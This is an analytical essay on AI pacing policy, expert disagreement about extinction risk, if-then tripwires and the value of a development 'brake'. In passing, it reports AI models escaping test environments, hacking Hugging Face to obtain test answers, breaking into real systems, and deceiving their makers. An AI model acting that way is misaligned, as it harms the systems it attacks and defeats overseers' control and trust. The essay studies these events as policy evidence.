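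The idea is that governments can develop the ability to slow or halt AI development before they know whether they will need it. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and 30 percent will not soon agree on whether to halt. They may still agree that a halt should be possible and on what evidence would justify one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories therefore ask the government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

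On July 28, the day the statement appeared, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by August 2. Of the July 28 signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Because almost half worked for Anthropic, the list represents the industry less broadly than its length suggests. The signatories do include very senior people, such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

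The statement contains no date, no trigger and no obligation for the companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option to pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The 70 public comments in akrolsmir's copy are more varied than that. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely ones. Dylan Moore of OpenAI doesn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good. He signed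 because somebody may attempt it anyway, and he would rather they followed a plan than improvised in a crisis. Only about 6 percent of signatories commented, so the comments don't show how common each view is, but some of these people clearly disagree about whether to slow down now.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using such agreements in AI policy to address a different dispute, between people worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and people worried about much more advanced AI. They argued that the method fits when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the campaign against anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and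 1960s, whose scientists kept to concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

The dispute over extinction risk seems to meet the first condition, since months of structured discussion between experts produced little convergence. Whether it meets the second depends on how soon AI could become dangerous, which the experts also dispute.

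Stix and Maas also warn that people may agree on words too vague to guide anyone. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts can easily agree with that because each can decide what counts as sufficient. Lauren Deason of Meta signed the July statement but noted that people would need much more clarity about what pacing means.

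Another danger is that the agreement may break down over a question nobody examined when making it, probably whether to use the tools for slowing down. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wants the tools built now but would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus before anyone used them. Clyde wants a slowdown soon. They could work together on the tools for years, then disagree about using them once they were ready.

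"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology", which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. But when members of both camps met at a workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, they found none. Their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November.

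It lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are forecasts:

1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the next decade.
3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. It may still fail at errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
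5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six are mostly about policy:

6. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. AIs should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
8. Developers should be open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow the industry.
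10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid self-improvement of AI inside a secretive company would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The explanation of the fourth point included a forecast that AIs in early 2029 would not be able to discover new science on their own. That already looks wrong, because by July 2026 Shantanu Jain of OpenAI was citing "frontier math breakthroughs" by AI in his comment on the pacing statement. So rivals can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. The policy points have held up better, because audits and government expertise are useful whether progress is fast or slow.

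However, none of the eleven points is a way to slow AI down or a rule for when to do it. The two camps agreed mainly on how people could monitor AI, and they still disagree about what monitoring will probably find.

### Choosing the trigger in advance

People can make the agreement less fragile by writing down the trigger before they know whom it will favor. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), using the example of an AI that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

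His trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model would have to keep determined users from getting this help from it and terrorists from stealing it. If the developer couldn't do both, it would have to refrain from releasing or even storing the model. In practice, it would probably need to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

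Nobody can run the definitive test of whether a model can help people make biological weapons, because it would involve people making real ones. Testers use easier substitutes, such as laboratory work on harmless microbes or questions about biology. A model that fails these tests probably can't help make a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The tests are therefore better at showing that a model is far from a tripwire than that it has crossed one, and some companies leave a safety margin by acting early.

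According to Karnofsky, people can accept such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Those who expect the capability next year will expect serious precautions then, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to do little more than run the tests. In a sequel, Karnofsky (2024) considers which capabilities should serve as tripwires.

He admits that nobody will ever be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, and that if progress is very fast, the commitments may not be ready in time. He also doubts that voluntary promises will keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a noncompliant rival gets close to building more capable models. This is reasonable for one company, but if they all have such a clause, the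 least careful competitor can release all the others from their commitments. The July statement has the opposite weakness, since it calls for tools that could slow everyone at once but doesn't specify when to use them.

### What a brake is worth

Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the chance that building superintelligence will cause a catastrophe. One says 1 percent and the other says 30 percent. Building yields 10 units of benefit, and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm. These values are only illustrative, and how to value extinction is a problem of its own. The simplest way to pool the estimates is to average them, which gives 15.5 percent. Building regardless then has an expected value of 10 − 0.155 × 100, or −5.5, while stopping has a value of 0, so governments should stop if those are the only options.

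Now add a brake that lowers the payoff by 1 and comes with a warning that shows in time which expert is right. If the optimist is right, governments let developers build, which is worth 10 − 1, or 9, before subtracting the brake. If the pessimist is right, governments stop them and get 0. The average is 4.5, or 3.5 after subtracting the brake. If the warning reveals nothing, governments still face an average risk of 15.5 percent and should stop, which leaves them with −1 because of the brake.

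Neither expert needs the information to choose, since building is worth 9 by the optimist's figures and −20 by the pessimist's. But neither can decide alone. The optimist would rather lose 1 on a brake than 9 to a halt, and the pessimist would rather lose 1 on a brake than 20 to a race. Both can support the brake because each expects the evidence to favor their side.

Real warnings are useful but imperfect. Suppose there are no false alarms, but if the pessimist is right, there is only some chance that a warning comes in time and people act on it. If no warning comes in time, or people ignore it, they keep building.

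| Chance that the brake works when needed | Value of having it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 65% | 0 |
| 50% | −1.5 |
| 10% | −5.5 |

The brake has to work about two times in three to be as good as stopping today, but only one time in ten to be as good as building regardless. If a timely warning has an 80 percent chance of appearing and people have an 80 percent chance of acting on it, the brake works 64 percent of the time, just short of what it needs to match stopping today. A planner who knew that a timely warning was much less likely to appear would stop even without one, but people in a race are more likely to treat the lack of a warning as permission to continue.

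### Whether a warning would come in time

The best reason to expect warnings is that some have already come. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown security flaw and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan reports that they were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Before that summer, researchers had discussed such behavior mostly in theory. Neither camp in the joint essay expects AI to go straight from harmless to uncontrollable, and each stage in between is a chance to notice trouble.

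But the incident also shows how people can miss a warning. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a tripwire that applied only to public launches would not have covered that model.

The intermediate stages could also pass quickly. If AI research accelerates as much as "AI 2027" predicts, a warning sign that would once have given a year's notice might give a few weeks. Some dangerous systems may show no warning signs during testing. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote of AI's good behavior that "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Both camps in the joint essay accept that evaluations often fail to detect misalignment.

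An event is useful as a trigger only if one expert predicts it and the other does not, however conspicuous it is. A pessimist may see the Hugging Face break-in as an early loss of control, while an optimist may see it as a security failure, caused by a system pursuing the score it was built to pursue and contained by ordinary defenses. The two sides that wrote the joint essay are working on measurements that could show which of their predicted futures is coming before either arrives. That work may do more for this position than another open letter would.

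Officials who might have to respond are divided too. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American security practitioners, who disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Asked whether operators could detect a runaway AI agent, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) points out that the survey closed on July 15, before the summer's incidents became known. Those incidents could have moved opinion in either direction, because they showed that warnings occur but also that AI systems can escape their limits.

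### Whether anyone would act on it

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The US government had also shown that it could act quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. Those measures restricted the use of finished models but did not limit how fast companies built the next ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

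A longer slowdown would cost far more than a delay of a few weeks. About 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a third of American wealth is in those stocks. Officials would have to risk some of that wealth because of a danger that half their advisers might doubt.

Even with a written trigger, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI, which was itself judging whether it had to pause, had not confirmed this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who were clear that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign that people are losing control of AI.

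Standards can also slip. In 2020, a list of signs that should stop AI development might well have included a model that deceives its makers. Researchers have since caught models doing this, and development continued. Continuing may have been right, since the deceptions were clumsy, but people find it easier to explain away a sign once it has appeared than to leave it off the list beforehand.

Given this record, it is hard to believe that a brake would have a two-in-three chance of working with today's institutions, though a one-in-ten chance is much easier to believe. Preparing to slow down therefore looks better than racing without a brake, but its supporters have not yet shown that it is better than stopping.

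### Preparing as a way to keep racing

The Next Web reports that the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the companies behind the July statement, "They could just stop." His complaint is about bad faith, but preparation could be a problem even if every signatory is sincere. A promise to slow down later makes it easier to justify going at full speed now. The statement sets no deadline, so the companies can keep preparing for as long as they like, and a plan to slow down at the last safe moment depends on knowing when that moment is.

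In the example, this objection is right if the brake replaces a halt, because a brake that works half the time is worth −1.5, which is worse than stopping. If the brake replaces an unrestrained race, it is an improvement of 4 units. Whether to accept it therefore depends on how likely a halt is without it. If campaigners reject the half-reliable brake to hold out for a halt, and a race follows if they fail, holding out is better only if the halt has more than a 73 percent chance of success. If the brake works just one time in five, that threshold falls to 18 percent, so campaigners have good reason to reject a bad brake even if a halt is unlikely.

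Supporters of preparation can reply that campaigners don't have to choose, because a halt needs many of the same tools. Governments have to be able to check on each other whether they agree to stop or to go slowly. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. That plan would need the tools too. Carroll argues for building the trust and infrastructure now because he thinks the world may soon want a ban.

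This is a good answer to the objection that the tools are pointless, but it doesn't justify developing AI at full speed while people build them. If the tools take three years and a dangerous system arrives in two, they won't be ready to use, even if there is a warning. Anyone who supports preparing should therefore want the tools finished before such a system arrives, and may have to accept some slowing now to make that happen.

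Developers could start preparing without the government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and said he would like developers to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework with independent checks. A company that sincerely wants the option to slow down could agree to this without changing its estimate of the risk. If it refused, Sinofsky's suspicion would look stronger, although Stephanie Chan of Google points out in her comment that antitrust rules also make it harder for companies to coordinate. A company that cited those rules as its reason for refusing could show it was sincere by asking for an exemption.

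## The case against slowing AI because of extinction risk

Donald Trump sees no need to slow AI because of extinction risk. On September 10, 2026, he told reporters that he had no concerns about AI wiping out humanity and that he was worried about losing the race, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Yann LeCun isn't worried about extinction either, but he thinks the kind of AI that most companies are racing to build is a dead end. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, object to governments acting on probabilities that nobody can justify.

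All four say extinction risk does not justify slowing AI, but their arguments don't fit together well. If LeCun is right about the technology, for example, the race matters much less than Trump thinks.

### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people have forgotten to ask for the evidence behind p(doom) estimates, as they would before acting on a claim that there was an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. They don't object to companies and private forecasters using such guesses. But they think a government has to justify its restrictions to the people who are made worse off, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

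They know of only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right. One is to reason from similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no similar past cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The future of AI depends on technical progress and politics, which nobody can model as reliably.

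That leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a nearly fiftyfold difference. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Forecasters can also earn trust by being right often, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare disasters. A forecaster could be perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. She would put a one-in-a-million disaster at 1 percent, ten thousand times too high. Under a standard scoring rule, she and a perfect forecaster would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the perfect forecaster had a 95 percent chance of a better score.

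That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect them more equally, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. Nobody answers that many, so a track record can't settle whether a risk is 1 percent or one in a million. It is better at exposing larger errors. A forecaster who never gave a probability below 10 percent would probably fall behind after about a thousand shared questions, and many estimates of AI risk are around 10 percent. Still, a good record on questions such as elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction well.

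Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster does better to overestimate. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. These explanations are plausible, but nobody can say how much to lower the estimates to account for them.

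They acknowledge that if a sound estimate put the risk of even a catastrophe short of extinction at 1 percent, the expected harm would be so great that governments should consider stopping AI development. A credible estimate of 5 percent would therefore defeat their argument, but they deny that anyone has a credible estimate.

### Two stories about aliens

Scott Alexander had already attacked a cruder argument from ignorance in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), in which people conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely unpredictable. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that "we should take the plunge."

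Alexander argues that uncertainty about what AI will do shouldn't reassure anyone. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, people wouldn't feel safe just because they didn't know what it would do. Past cases don't help much with AI either, because different comparisons suggest opposite risks. No major invention since agriculture has killed everybody, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

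Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy. They largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. They argue that if a fear only has to be terrible and unrefuted to justify action, it can justify almost anything. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Another skeptic makes a similar complaint in an exchange at *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, telling an opponent, "You only appeal to uncertainty."

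In Alexander's story people can see a ship, whereas in Narayanan and Kapoor's they have only two people's word that aliens are coming. Much of the dispute is about which story is more like AI. In 2024 a skeptic could reasonably say that there was no visible evidence of danger yet. AI systems have since broken into real companies during tests, which is visible evidence of danger but doesn't show that extinction is likely.

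Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 percent. That person would then have to give 50 percent each to AI killing everyone, AI making everyone rich, and AI changing very little. These add up to 150 percent, even though at most one of them can happen. Alexander himself makes a similar objection to people who list a hundred possible outcomes and give each 1 percent.

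Not knowing the risk doesn't justify any particular estimate of it, but governments still have to choose a policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how they can know that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, while Yoshua Bengio puts it on those who want to proceed. As long as experts disagree, whichever side has the burden will lose, so the choice of who bears it largely determines the policy.

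### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient to harm from AI instead of restricting who may build it. Their measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and stronger defenses for software and other infrastructure. These would help whether or not superintelligence is possible.

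Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a high priority. This makes sense, but observing an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely, whereas people may be able to learn some of what they most want to know about advanced AI only by building it.

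They also doubt that anyone would give a dangerous AI much power. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them from a shop as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. They consider deception by AI a serious engineering problem, but they think developers can test for it with help from other AIs. Developers can also limit an AI, for example by giving it access only to what it needs for a task.

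Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting who may build powerful AI would make matters worse. The knowledge is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so enforcement would need to become steadily harsher. Everyone would also depend on a few companies, whose mistakes would affect everyone. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Restrictions could provide a delay of that length, but a longer one might require governments to license each model and control which research people can publish. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires legislators and many agencies to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a company.

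The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of this argument. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. In June, after the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two best models, Mozilla's chief technology officer argued that such restrictions don't make anyone safer (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). These cases are evidence against keeping finished models from people who need them for defense, but weaker evidence against building new models more slowly, which would give defenders more time to prepare.

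The same break-in counts against another part of their view. In September 2025, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay that located the danger in deploying AI rather than developing it, which is why they worry less about how fast it improves. But the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The guide also described AI researchers as "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. Ten months later, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement reported that leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that self-improvement won't overcome limits in the outside world, but their claim that it was far off now looks much weaker.

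Some of this argument would still hold if 5 percent were a credible estimate of extinction risk. If restrictions make everyone depend on a few companies, that is true however large the risk is. But most of the measures they recommend would work better against hackers and badly designed systems than against a superintelligence. They admit that one of these measures, promoting open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still promote open models, cautiously and ready to change course, because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI. Someone who gave extinction a 5 percent chance would probably disagree with them about that, and would have reason to want restrictions as well as resilience.

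### Reasons to think the risk is low

LeCun has called talk of extinction "complete B.S.", according to Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*. He reasons that large language models, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach human-level intelligence. In January 2026, New York University's mathematics institute summarized an interview in which he warned that relying on these models was leading the industry toward a dead end (NYU Courant, 2026). He thinks truly intelligent systems will have to understand the physical world.

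LeCun's technical objection to language models is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. He is working on an alternative to language models, and if he succeeds, the objection will no longer apply. He would then have to rely on his expectation that progress will be gradual and that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he called a sudden leap to superintelligence "utterly impossible". The response in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* calls that claim too strong and puts the chance of a leap over a period of months above 10 percent.

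Other critics think extinction would be physically difficult. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list three ways in which one species has wiped out another, which are competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argue that AI doesn't compete with people, because people supply its electricity and chips. It can't hunt them unless somebody gives it weapons of mass destruction, and its carbon emissions are small compared with those of construction or transport. To do without people, AI would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and each step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Until that economy existed, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, much as people need the plants that make their oxygen.

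That is a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon and survive. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could do so later, since Richards and colleagues accept that an AI with a fully automated economy might decide to get rid of people, and a patient AI could wait for one. Checkpoints also work only if people use them. One example Richards and colleagues give supports the other side. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, they mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. Any deaths the plants caused were a side effect of their growth, which is much how MIRI fears a superintelligence could kill people.

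The four researchers also ask why people don't stop all AI research if extinction is a plausible risk. They suspect most AI researchers would reject that, and infer that these researchers don't believe in the danger. This doesn't follow, because a person can believe in the danger and still think a halt would fail or sacrifice too much. AI Impacts' survey the same year also found that many researchers took the danger seriously.

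Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people who warn of extinction say what is at risk but are too vague about the hazard, which they describe only as "AI". This is a fair criticism of one-sentence warnings, but not of MIRI, which describes the hazard as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Benthall also thinks extinction is much less likely than more ordinary harms, as do Richards and colleagues. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, worries that doomsaying draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the industry. They may be right about priorities, since attention is limited, but whether extinction talk distracts people doesn't affect how likely extinction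 is.

### What the break-ins of 2026 showed

Some security experts saw the year's incidents as a familiar problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said in September that they had "generally been security incidents", as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He thinks better security may be the more achievable place to start if the immediate danger is AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes skeptics who blame the Hugging Face break-in on poor isolation, exposed passwords and excessive privileges, while others see the beginnings of a machine civilization. The evidence includes more than 70,000 messages and files, enough for each side to find support for its view.

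In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed operations more than alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on alignment. It said the faulty tests had given the models the opportunity, but their own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. The security experts can therefore be right that poor security made the break-ins possible, but it doesn't follow that better security is enough.

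Dinaburg doesn't say that they are. He declined to predict the future and said that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne pointed out that ten thousand agents working together are a different kind of opponent from human attackers, who have to sleep. In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had already urged policymakers to see Mythos Preview as a problem of control as well as misuse, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Fixing the security gaps is sensible whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in two. It is a case against slowing down only for someone who also believes that ordinary security will keep working as AI improves.

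The events of 2026 have made some of the skeptics' claims harder to defend. Language models have made breakthroughs in mathematics, so they are at least not a dead end for serious intellectual work. The year's events have also weakened the claims that a system is harmless until somebody puts it to use and that AI does damage only when a person directs it to. Other claims have held up. AI still depends on people for its power and chips, no system has gone from harmless to unstoppable overnight, and Hugging Face contained the attack with ordinary defenses and other AI models.

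People who think the risk is tiny can support better security, human control of nuclear weapons and work on today's harms without supporting a slowdown. But their argument against a slowdown depends on the risk being far below 5 percent, so they would have to give it up if they accepted a credible estimate that high. Their points about dependence would still help in deciding which parts of the economy to keep under human control.

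### Losing time, or losing to China

An opponent of slowing down can also accept that the risk is real and argue that delay would do more harm than good. Part of the harm is that benefits such as cures would arrive later, and economists have tried to weigh this loss against the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's view supports this argument less than one might expect, because they think the benefits of AI will take decades to spread. Factories likewise took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If so, slowing frontier development for a year or two would delay the benefits of AI only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor object much more to governments deciding who may build AI than to slower progress.

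Trump objects to slowing down because, he said, America will be "put in a very bad position" unless it wins. He estimated its lead over China at about a year, according to Constantin. A senior Pentagon official dismissed that week's warnings from AI researchers as a "doom loop" (Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Trump says he sees no danger, and neither man's position depends on weighing it. Trump's estimate also makes slowing down look less harmful to America than he suggests, because a country that is a year ahead could spend several months on safety and still lead. But it might not want to rely on an estimate of how far behind its rival is.

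*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a stronger case, because it doesn't need the danger to be small. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reason. The effects of AI may be gradual at first, but that doesn't mean AI is like earlier technologies. The essay argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their means of attack, and must keep control of where the technology goes.

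This argument could hold even if a 5 percent estimate of extinction risk is credible, depending on what the rival does. Suppose that racing carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and, if people survive, a 20 percent chance that the rival comes to dominate. Slowing down unilaterally cuts the risk of extinction to 3 percent but doubles the chance of domination to 40 percent. Racing then has the lower expected loss if domination by the rival is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If the rival would race just as recklessly on its own, slowing down might not reduce the risk of extinction at all, and the case for racing would be stronger.

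But if both countries slow down, and the risk falls to 3 percent while the chance of domination stays at 20 percent, slowing is better even for someone who thinks living under the rival would be as bad as extinction. The strategic argument therefore supports chip controls, stronger defenses and refusing to stop alone, but it gives no reason to reject a joint slowdown that each side could verify. Its supporters also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that export controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and with LeCun, who wants powerful models to be open to everyone, including China.

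## What to believe when experts disagree

The case against slowing AI is much stronger if the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent than if it is 5 percent, and people who have studied the question for years can't agree which is closer to the truth. Two hypothetical researchers, Rosa and Martin, have read the same papers and discussed them at length. Rosa puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 20 percent, and Martin puts it at 0.1 percent. Neither has made an obvious mistake, and before learning of the disagreement, each thought the other about equally sensible. Philosophers disagree about how much Rosa and Martin should change their estimates after learning that they differ.

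### Giving the other person equal weight

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who judge a horse race, each having thought beforehand that the other was an equally good judge. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now think the other equally likely to be right. If you could reasonably be 70 percent sure of your own verdict every time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that your friend had been wrong in about seventy of them and was the worse judge, without ever checking a result. Elga finds that absurd, and concludes that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own, which is called the equal-weight view.

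Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches much the same conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can use his own calculation as a reason to favor his answer, because the calculation is what they disagree about. To favor it, he needs an independent reason, such as having seen his friend drink most of the wine.

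Even people who are nearly certain should take disagreement seriously. In another of Christensen's cases, a lottery has a million tickets, and you have to add up three numbers on a ticket to find out whether it has won. You check your friend's ticket and find that it lost, as you expected, but she checks it and finds that it won. You had excellent reason to be sure, but your confidence should fall a long way, because she adds as well as you do. Similarly, Martin is 99.9 percent sure that AI won't kill everyone by 2100, but he can't answer Rosa just by telling her how sure he is.

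Christensen does let you dismiss some answers. If your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can ignore her, because you have made a simple check that almost never fails and she evidently hasn't. Martin can't assume that Rosa skipped a check like this. He may feel that 20 percent can be dismissed because no technology has ever wiped out humanity, but she knows that too, and she has an argument for why superintelligence would be different.

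Even if they give each other equal weight, it isn't obvious what estimate they should settle on. The average of their estimates is about 10 percent, which would require Rosa to halve hers and Martin to multiply his by a hundred. They could instead compromise on the odds of extinction, which are 1 to 4 for Rosa and 1 to 999 for Martin. If each changes the odds by the same factor, about 16, they meet at 1 to 63, or 1.6 percent. Elga, who doesn't insist on simple averaging, says your new probability should be the one you would have thought right before working through the issue, if someone had told you how the disagreement would arise, but few people have any such expectation about estimates of extinction.

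Elga also thinks that peers are rarer than they seem. He defines a peer as someone you would expect to be right as often as you are when you disagree. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and have long disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann already thinks Beth is usually wrong about such things, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal-weight view lets Ann keep her opinion. Rosa and Martin may be in the same position if they have long disagreed about whether AI will develop goals of its own and whether people could recover from a failure.

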